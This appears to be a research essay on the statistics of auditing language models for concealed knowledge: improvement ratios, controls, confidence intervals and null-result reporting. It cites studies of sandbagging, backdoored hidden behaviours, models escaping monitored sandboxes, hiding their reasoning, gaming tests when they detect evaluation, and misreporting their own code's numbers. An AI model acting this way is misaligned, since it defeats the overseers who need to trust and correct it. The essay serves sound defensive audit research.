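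In the 100-fact design, each fact has 20 possible versions, so guessing succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who gets 40 facts right does eight times as well as guessing. The lower confidence limit on the attacker's accuracy is 31.7%, so the auditor can claim a ratio of at least 6.34. The natural logarithm of 6.34 is 1.85, which is a valid lower bound on epsilon.

The k-way formula gives a somewhat higher bound of 2.18 for the same result. It takes the logarithm of an odds ratio. The odds of success are 0.464 at an accuracy of 31.7% and 0.053 at 5%, a ratio of 8.8. Both bounds hold only if the facts were drawn at random.

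The logarithm of an improvement ratio over default answers does not measure how much a model conceals. Suppose a model knows none of the answers to a set of four-option questions. By default it refuses 80% of them and guesses the rest, so it gets 5% right. After elicitation it guesses every time and gets 25% right. The ratio is 5 and its logarithm is 1.6, even though the model had no knowledge of the answers to conceal.

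The opposite error is also possible. A model that states every planted fact to anyone who asks conceals none of them, so its ratio over its default answers is 1 and the logarithm of that ratio is zero, even though the model leaks every fact.

It would therefore be wrong to treat the logarithm of Qwen3-VL-8B's odds ratio of about 2.0 as epsilon. The researchers did not draw that study's facts at random, or measure how many a model could guess from the questions. Some would be easy to guess, such as "the United States" for where the founder of Falun Gong settled after leaving China. An auditor could estimate the effect of guessing by putting the same questions to a model that never learned about these events.

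### What else raises the ratio

#### Choosing questions the model answers badly

Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 960 questions correctly. An auditor asks each question five times and keeps the 100 with the worst results. By luck alone, about 30 questions will have no correct answers and about 150 will have one, so the success rate on the worst 100 will be about 14%. If the auditor asks these 100 questions again, using an elicitation method that does nothing, the success rate will return to about 50%, for an apparent improvement ratio of about 3.6.

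This is regression to the mean, and the remedy is to measure the default rate with new replies. Casademunt and colleagues used five replies to choose the questions and ten to measure disclosure. The five came from Qwen3-32B, so lucky or unlucky answers cannot explain Qwen3-VL-8B's gain.

The figure of 2.8 applies to the questions the researchers chose. That selection still matters, because deliberately difficult questions have a lower default rate and leave more room for improvement. If Qwen3-VL-8B stated 60% of the facts by default on the other 860 questions, its ratio there could not exceed 1.7.

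#### Pooled and longer answers

Pooling replies raises disclosure without any elicitation. Qwen3-VL-8B stated 14.1% of the facts in a single default reply and 26.5% across ten, a ratio of 1.9. An auditor who compared single default replies with ten pooled replies from the fine-tuned model would report a ratio of 5.2.

The number of replies changes the result even when the auditor treats both sides alike. With single replies, fine-tuning raised disclosure from 14.1% to 52.3%, a ratio of 3.7 and a difference of 38 percentage points. With ten replies, the ratio fell to 2.8 but the difference rose to 47 percentage points. The single-reply figures describe a user who asks once, and the ten-reply figures describe a user who asks ten times.

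Length has a similar effect, because a longer answer has room for more facts. When the model was made to continue a document, it wrote much longer text and revealed more facts than it did with the other methods that supply an opening. Casademunt and colleagues think it revealed more because the text was longer. Even GPT-4.1-mini, whose answers supplied the list of facts, stated only 82% of them in a single reply. The auditor should therefore compare replies of similar length.

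#### Generic prompts and training data

Some methods that appear to encourage honesty may work for a different reason. When the researchers replaced the 16 truthful answers in the prompt with random chat exchanges, Qwen3-32B still became noticeably more honest. They suggest that the model's censorship training may not hold up in long conversations. Including 32 truthful answers worked less well than including 16.

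Training on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful. Training on the same instructions with answers written by a DeepSeek model did not help. The original answers may have weakened the censorship or passed on some attitudes of the Western model that wrote them.

These controls weaken the claim that honesty training in particular caused the gain. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the models already held the facts, because random chat and general instructions are unlikely to have taught them about Liu Xiaobo's arrest.

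One kind of training data in the study, used as a control, could have improved the model's results by teaching it new facts. It consisted of 1,800 questions on censored topics with answers from GPT-4.1-mini, which also supplied the facts for the test. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes two effects of training in general: elicitation, which makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, and creation, which extends what it can do. An auditor can rule out creation for planted facts by keeping them out of the elicitation data, but ruling it out for skills is much harder.

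#### Better answers from a model that hides nothing

A model can fail to use information it holds even if it was not trained to hide it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small Qwen model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so half its answers were correct.

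The probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" were more informative. It always gave "yes" the higher probability, but by a wider margin for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 82%. The improvement ratio is 1.6, out of a maximum of 2. An auditor could mistake this ratio for evidence of concealment, although a strong bias towards "yes" explains it.

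Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar problem when comparing six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The models judged whether statements, some containing a negation, were true. A simple classifier could read the right answer almost perfectly from every model's internal activity, but several models did not use this information in their answers before assistant training, which largely corrected the problem. Before that training, these models would have had a large improvement ratio even though nobody had taught them to conceal anything.

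### Subtracting the gain of a benign control

To allow for improvements of this kind, an auditor can apply the same elicitation to a benign control model and subtract its gain. Statisticians call the result a difference of differences:

excess gain = (suspect's elicited rate − its default rate) − (control's elicited rate − its default rate)

Suppose the honesty training that raised Qwen3-VL-8B by 47 points also raised a benign model from 60% to 75%. The excess gain would be about 32 points.

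This calculation assumes that the suspect would have gained 15 points if it had been hiding nothing. If it had instead improved by the control's ratio of 1.25, it would have reached only 33%, and the excess would be 40 points. If its odds had doubled, as the control's did, it would have reached 42%, and the excess would be 31 points. The choice of assumption matters less when the two models have similar default rates, so the auditor should look for a control whose default rate is close to the suspect's.

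Casademunt and colleagues cannot make this correction, because they tested their uncensored reference model, GPT-4.1-mini, only without elicitation. It would have been a poor control anyway, because it stated 97.8% of the facts across ten replies, which left almost no room for a gain. A better candidate might be a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on an uncensored Llama model. The researchers excluded it because it gave false answers much less often than the original.

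One control may not be enough. In the sandbagging audit by Taylor and colleagues, prompting improved one of the two sandbaggers less than it improved two benign models. Measured against either of those models, the sandbagger's excess gain would have been negative, although it was hiding a great deal.

### A confidence interval for the ratio

The published standard errors for Qwen3-VL-8B are 2.9 percentage points for the default rate and 3.3 for the rate after fine-tuning. An interval for a ratio is easier to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where errors in either direction are closer to symmetrical. If the two rates are independent, then

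standard error of ln(ratio) ≈ √((s₁/p₁)² + (s₀/p₀)²)

Here p₁ and s₁ are the elicited rate and its standard error, and p₀ and s₀ are the same for the default rate. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide each standard error by its rate, which gives 0.045 for the elicited rate and 0.109 for the default rate. The combined standard error is 0.118.
2. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is 1.016, and go 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The limits are 0.78 and 1.25.
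3. Convert the limits back from logarithms. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 2.2 to 3.5.

For the difference, the corresponding interval is 38 to 55 points.

About 85% of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the default rate, because an error of 3 points is a much larger share of 26% than of 73%. The ratio is most uncertain when the default rate is very low. If a model states 1 of 100 independent facts by default and 3 after elicitation, the ratio is 3, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 28.

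#### Why questions are the sampling unit

The study's 1,500 or more facts belong to only 90 questions, so they are not independent evidence. A model that refuses a question omits all of that question's facts, and one that repeats the official account of an event may contradict several facts at once.

If the facts were independent, the standard error of the default rate would be about 1.1 points, and the interval for the ratio would be 2.5 to 3.0. The published standard error is 2.9 points, which is the value expected from about 230 independent facts. Treating all the facts as independent would therefore make the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

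Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the same effect in ordinary benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error.

The bootstrap is a practical way to calculate an interval for the ratio. The auditor draws 90 questions at random from the original 90, allowing repeats, and keeps all the facts and replies that belong to each. The auditor then calculates the ratio for this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Both rates come from the same questions each time, so the method also accounts for any correlation between them. If the correlation were 0.5, for example, the interval for Qwen3-VL-8B would narrow to about 2.3 to 3.3.

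*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason and cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

An auditor who wants to generalise to other censored topics may need to treat each topic, rather than each question, as one observation, because a model may censor some topics much more heavily than others. The 90 questions cover 12 topics, so the sample size would be only 12.

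### The 40% gap in "Inside-Out"

Gekhman and colleagues report that models hold on average 40% more knowledge internally than they express. The figure compares two ways of ranking possible answers, so it does not mean that the models conceal 40% of what they know.

The researchers asked three models about 1,700 questions each, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. External methods use the probabilities the model assigns to its output, including the probability that it would label an answer correct if prompted. The internal method is a classifier that reads the model's hidden activity.

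One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The question has eight pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The best external method ranked five pairs correctly (62.5%), and the internal classifier ranked all eight correctly (100%). The relative gap is 60%, or a ratio of 1.6. A random ranking would get about half the pairs right, so a score of 62.5% represents little knowledge.

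The 40% gap amounted to a gain of only 2.5 percentage points in the accuracy of answers that a user could obtain by sampling. When the researchers used the internal ranking to pick one of the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they also included correct answers that the models had never produced.

The relative gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, but this does not show that Gemma conceals more. Llama's gap was small largely because it was good at judging answers when asked, which raised the denominator. Its internal classifier had a much larger advantage over the other external methods.

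Villuri and colleagues question how much of this kind of knowledge is hidden. In their logic test, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" contained most of the information a classifier could find inside the model. The classifier's AUC exceeded that of the probabilities by 0.076 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.008 for the largest. When models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as the classifier did.

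These results do not refute Gekhman and colleagues, who also included output probabilities in their baseline and still found a gap. Judging a logical conclusion given in the prompt may also differ from recalling who someone married. But Villuri and colleagues' text-only comparison would usefully test the 40% figure.

An internal classifier may also detect how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Classifiers that read another model's internal activity often did about as well as those that read the model's own. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones. Where they disagreed, reading the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge and none for mathematics. Gekhman and colleagues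 partly avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question, but a classifier that reads a different model would still be a good control.

### Gains measured in computing power

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* states that elicitation can improve performance by as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training. The range resembles the findings of Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They define the compute-equivalent gain as

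compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train the original model, and C′ is the amount needed to train a model that performs as well without the improvement. A gain of 5 does not mean that the model answers five times as many questions, so the gain can't be compared with Qwen3-VL-8B's ratio of 2.8.

Much of the gain may also have nothing to do with hidden abilities. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, whose training took about 20 times as much computing power, on several tests of facts and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate a gain of more than 20, but some of Toolformer's answers came from the search engine.

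The figures also vary widely between tests. Instruction training gave a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, could often calculate only a minimum gain, and have little confidence in the individual estimates. The gains can help estimate how much a model might improve after release, but they do not measure what it was withholding.

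### Which claims the ratios support

To show that a gain reflects hidden knowledge, an auditor needs other evidence that the model knew the facts. Dingeto's recognition test could provide some, but planting facts and separately checking that the model knows them would provide stronger evidence.

An improvement ratio cannot measure a model's total hidden knowledge, because the result depends on the elicitation method. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting recovered the abilities of password-locked and circuit-broken models on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' abilities. An auditor who tried only prompts on that task would have seen little improvement and missed the hidden ability.

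The table assumes that the auditor has replaced the observed rates with confidence limits.

| Claim | Elicited success divided by guessing | Elicited success divided by default answers |
|---|---|---|
| The elicited answers reveal information held by the model | Supported, if someone drew the facts at random | Needs a guessing rate as well |
| Epsilon is at least a certain value | Supported, if someone drew the facts at random | Not supported |
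| The model states more of these facts after elicitation | Needs the default rate | Supported, if both sides use the same questions and number of replies |
| The concealment gap is at least a certain number of points | Needs the default rate and a correction for lucky guesses | Needs both underlying rates and a correction for lucky guesses |
| The model held the facts before elicitation | Needs proof that the elicitation did not supply them | Needs the same proof and a correction for lucky guesses |
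| The gain is larger than a model that hides nothing would show | Needs default rates and benign controls | Needs benign controls |
| One model conceals more than another | Not supported | Not supported |
| The model has no further hidden knowledge | Not supported | Not supported |
| The model intends to deceive | Not supported | Not supported |

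## When the audit finds nothing

A privacy audit that detects no leakage gives a lower bound of zero on epsilon. Epsilon is never negative, so its true value could still be anything from zero to infinity. Similarly, an auditor who elicits no hidden facts from a model has not shown that the model conceals nothing, because the elicitation may have been too weak. To find out, the auditor has to try the same method on facts that the model is known to be hiding.

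### A bound of zero without any privacy protection

Bridges, Tombs and Stanley (2023), in *Are Normalizing Flows the Key to Unlocking the Exponential Mechanism?*, audited models that use hospital records to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die or will stay more than three days. They trained models with no privacy protection, with DP-SGD, and with a new method whose privacy they could not prove. They ran Steinke and colleagues' single-run audit 50 times for each kind of model, and each run gave a lower bound on privacy loss. Because about one in 20 such bounds may be too high, they reported the third highest of the 50. It was zero for all three kinds, including the models with no protection.

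The attack guessed "in" for the half of the records with the highest scores and "out" for the rest. Guessing about every record makes it easy to miss a leak that affects only a few people. Suppose a model fully exposes 100 of 10,000 records and reveals nothing about the others. An attacker who guesses about all of them will get around 5,050 right, but the auditor needs at least 5,083 correct guesses for a bound above zero. If the attacker could pick out the 100 exposed records and guess only about those, the bound would be 3.49.

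Bridges and colleagues also tried a stronger attack. They trained 1,000 comparison models on random halves of the data and checked whether the target model responded to each record more like the models trained with it or those trained without it. The attack found some leakage from the simpler of their two kinds of unprotected model, at best identifying 0.1% of the members while wrongly flagging 0.001% of the non-members. Those rates would give an epsilon of 4.6, although such a small false-positive rate is hard to measure and a confidence bound would be lower.

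The other kind of model was a small recurrent neural network. The stronger attack succeeded on some of the networks protected with DP-SGD and none of the unprotected ones. Protection should make attacks less successful, so these results are a poor guide to which networks are more private. Bridges and colleagues conclude that the attacks were too weak. They suggest that the models may have been too small to memorise much, or that changes made to the hospital data before its release may have protected the patients.

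### Estimating what the audit missed

Bridges and colleagues could not tell whether the attack missed traces of the records or the models had kept none. A concealment auditor who plants facts can tell the difference, because the possession check separately shows which of them the model holds. If the elicitation method fails to bring out a fact the model holds, the method is at fault. Its recall on the planted facts that the model holds indicates what share of other secrets it would have caught.

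Suppose a model hides 100 planted facts, and the auditor's method recovers 60 of them. The same method finds 12 secrets that nobody planted. If it finds unplanted secrets at the same 60% rate, the model has about 12/0.6 = 20 of them, and the auditor has missed about eight. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by releasing tagged fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

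To put a range on the estimate, the auditor can use Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two shares, to check for each possible total whether 12 out of that total is too high or too low to be consistent with 60 out of 100. With a 2.5% chance of error at each end, the range is 14 to 31 secrets. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of natural secrets. Planting more facts would hardly narrow the range, because it would still be 14 to 29 even if the auditor knew that recall was exactly 60%.

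The same calculation gives an upper limit on the number of natural secrets when the audit finds none. If the method had recovered 60 planted facts and no natural ones, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the model has at most three natural secrets. If it had recovered only five planted facts, finding no natural secrets would be consistent with as many as 80.

These figures depend on three assumptions:

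- The 12 natural secrets are real. Nobody drew them at random, so the auditor has to confirm them in some other way. If three are inventions, the estimate falls to 15.
- The method finds or misses each secret independently. If one habit of refusal protects all of a model's natural secrets, the method may miss every one of them together. With a recall of 60%, the chance of missing four independent secrets is about 3%, but the chance of missing four that stand or fall together is 40%.
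- Natural secrets are as easy to recover as planted ones. This is the most doubtful of the three, and researchers have some evidence on it.

### Methods that work on one kind of secret and fail on another

In Cywiński and colleagues' study, the auditor identified the user's gender 98% of the time by having the model complete a user's message, but the same method failed on the censored Chinese models. Casademunt and colleagues tried several versions, including one in which the user objects to the model's first answer and one that leaves that answer out, but none solved the problem.

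An auditor relying on the 98% figure would have concluded that Qwen3-VL-8B had almost nothing more to reveal, but fine-tuning it on honesty brought out about four times as many facts.

Descriptions of active internal features had worked well on the gender models, but they too were much less useful on the censored models, where most of the features reflected words already in the text. Casademunt and colleagues left the method out of their main comparison.

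Recall on planted secrets can also underestimate recall on concealment that wasn't planted. Cywiński and colleagues filled the prompt with examples of an assistant revealing secrets, but their models still did not reveal their own, possibly because the prompts had room for too few examples. Casademunt and colleagues used a similar method, with 16 truthful answers in the prompt, and it was one of the most effective methods on the censored models.

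Lie detectors have the same difficulty. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small classifiers on replies from four language models that had been told to lie or to tell the truth. With full access to the models' internal activity, the classifiers had an average AUC of 0.99 on new examples of the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. For Llama and Mistral, they did no better than chance on lies in which the model avoids its usual answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. More training data usually made results on other kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the classifiers became more specialised.

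### How the model learned the secret

*AuditBench* shows how much an audit's success depends on the training that produced the hidden behaviour. It trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or inventing citations about AI safety. It taught each behaviour with either conversations in which the assistant shows it or 40,000 documents that describe it. It then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate replies that gave nothing away or by also penalising confessions. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training produced 56 models.

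An AI agent then investigated each model. It could chat with the model and, in most set-ups, use one of 12 additional tools. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model and set-up.

The agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and then trained to imitate unrevealing replies. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and penalized for confessing. If the auditor in the earlier example found 12 secrets, the first rate would imply a total of about 23 and the second about 54.

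The best tool overall had another model write many opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of as a chat. The tool raised success to 86.6% on the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the results worse.

The 100-fact design resembles the easiest group, because it also teaches facts through documents and then trains the model on denials. It would probably overestimate recall for many natural secrets. To reduce this problem, an auditor could use several methods of teaching and concealing facts, assign each fact to one method at random, and report recall separately for each method. The lowest figure would be the safest estimate for natural secrets. It could still be too high, since *AuditBench* warns that behaviours from narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find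 than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

Recall also depends on who uses the tools. When the agent had a simple version of the text-completion tool, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of the runs. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for flattery. An auditor should therefore measure recall with the same people or agents, tools and time limits as in the search for natural secrets.

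### Why recall on a small model does not apply to a large one

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok and colleagues tested whether a model that conceals one topic can be detected from its writing about something else. They collected short stories from their concealing models and from the original ones, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Random guessing would be right half the time.

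The classifiers were 98% accurate when the concealment came from training and 63% accurate when it came from a prompt. Training had made the models less fluent and more repetitive, so the classifiers may have detected this damage rather than the concealment. This is another reason secrets planted by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to find.

Concealment by prompt was harder to detect even in the most favourable test, where the classifier was trained and tested on the same model and its accuracy was at most 73%. In a more realistic test, the classifier was trained on other models that were hiding other topics, and it failed in most cases. Ten computer science students read stories from one model hiding its knowledge of athletes. They were right 64% of the time for concealment by prompt and 70% for concealment by training, but often disagreed with one another.

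Ashok and colleagues then tested concealment by prompt in Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, again under the most favourable conditions. The classifiers did no better than chance, giving every story the same label, and a larger classifier did not help. Across six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, concealment by prompt became harder to detect as the models grew, while concealment by training remained easy to detect at every size.

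The failure on large models is also a null result. A classifier that gives every story the same label has found no trace, but a better one might. The trend across the Qwen models makes it more likely that the traces do become fainter in larger models. Either way, an auditor can't assume that recall measured on an 8-billion-parameter model will be the same on one with 70 billion or more. The auditor has to plant facts in the large model itself, which usually requires the developer's help. Planting secrets in a prompt is much easier because it requires no training.

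Recall may also fall from one generation of models to the next. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models tried to escape from simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched their actions. In the least protected environment, earlier models escaped without setting off an alarm in fewer than 15% of their attempts. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off did so in 45% of its attempts, although it refused to try in 64% of all runs.

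### Planted facts that look like a test

A model that recognises planted facts as part of a test may treat them differently from natural secrets. Current models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of tests rose from almost none to nearly that of US models within a few months.

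A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose moved its score substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved the score in the other.

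peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from a single added line, which said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, the line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate only went from 57% to 53%. The added line gave away what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a test, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice calls the work very tentative.

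The same post shows how easily an auditor can misread a low score. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of peralice's other tasks, and the few runs marked as cheating looked at first like errors by the grading program. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code.

These findings suggest that the planted facts in a concealment audit should not be recognizable as a test. A hundred questions about the allergies of people who appear nowhere else are likely to look like one. If the model treats them as a test of honesty, it may disclose the planted facts easily while still hiding its natural secrets. Recall will then be too high, and the auditor will underestimate what is missing. If the model treats them as a test of whether it can keep a secret, it may withhold the planted facts more than the natural ones, and recall will be too low.

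An auditor can make planted facts less conspicuous by putting them in ordinary kinds of documents and spreading the questions among unrelated ones. The auditor can check whether this worked by asking a separate model to pick out the planted facts from a mixed list. The auditor can also look for mentions of testing in the audited model's written reasoning, but finding none would be weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed the test. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could also solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the best earlier model tested could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes.

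### What a null report should state

A report that an audit found no hidden knowledge should give readers enough information to judge what the audit could have found:

- **Recall.** The report should state how many planted facts the model was hiding and how many the auditors recovered, with separate figures for each way of planting and concealing them. It should also say whether the auditors planted the facts in the audited model or in a different one.
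- **The interval.** Recovering six facts out of ten and 60 out of 100 both give a recall of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88% for the first and 50% to 70% for the second.
- **Access.** The auditors may have seen only the model's replies, or may also have had its internal activity or permission to retrain it. In Goyal and colleagues' study, adding the activity of one internal layer raised the average AUC for familiar kinds of lie by 0.13.
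- **Effort.** This includes the auditors' time, the number of questions and the computing power. Without any internal activity, Goyal and colleagues' classifiers reached an average AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 example replies. With one internal layer, 100 examples were enough for 0.92.
- **Kinds of secret.** Isolated facts, hidden instructions, skills and habits of behaviour may each need different methods, so recall for one kind does not apply to the others.

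For the 100-fact example, the report might read: "We found no natural secrets. Using the same methods on the same model, we recovered 60 of 100 planted facts (95% interval 50% to 70%). Two auditors worked for 80 hours with full access to the model's weights. If natural secrets are as easy to find as the planted ones, and we find or miss each independently, we can say with 95% confidence that the model has at most three. The planted facts were isolated, and the model learned them from documents and was trained to deny them. We did not test for hidden skills or for instructions concealed in a prompt."
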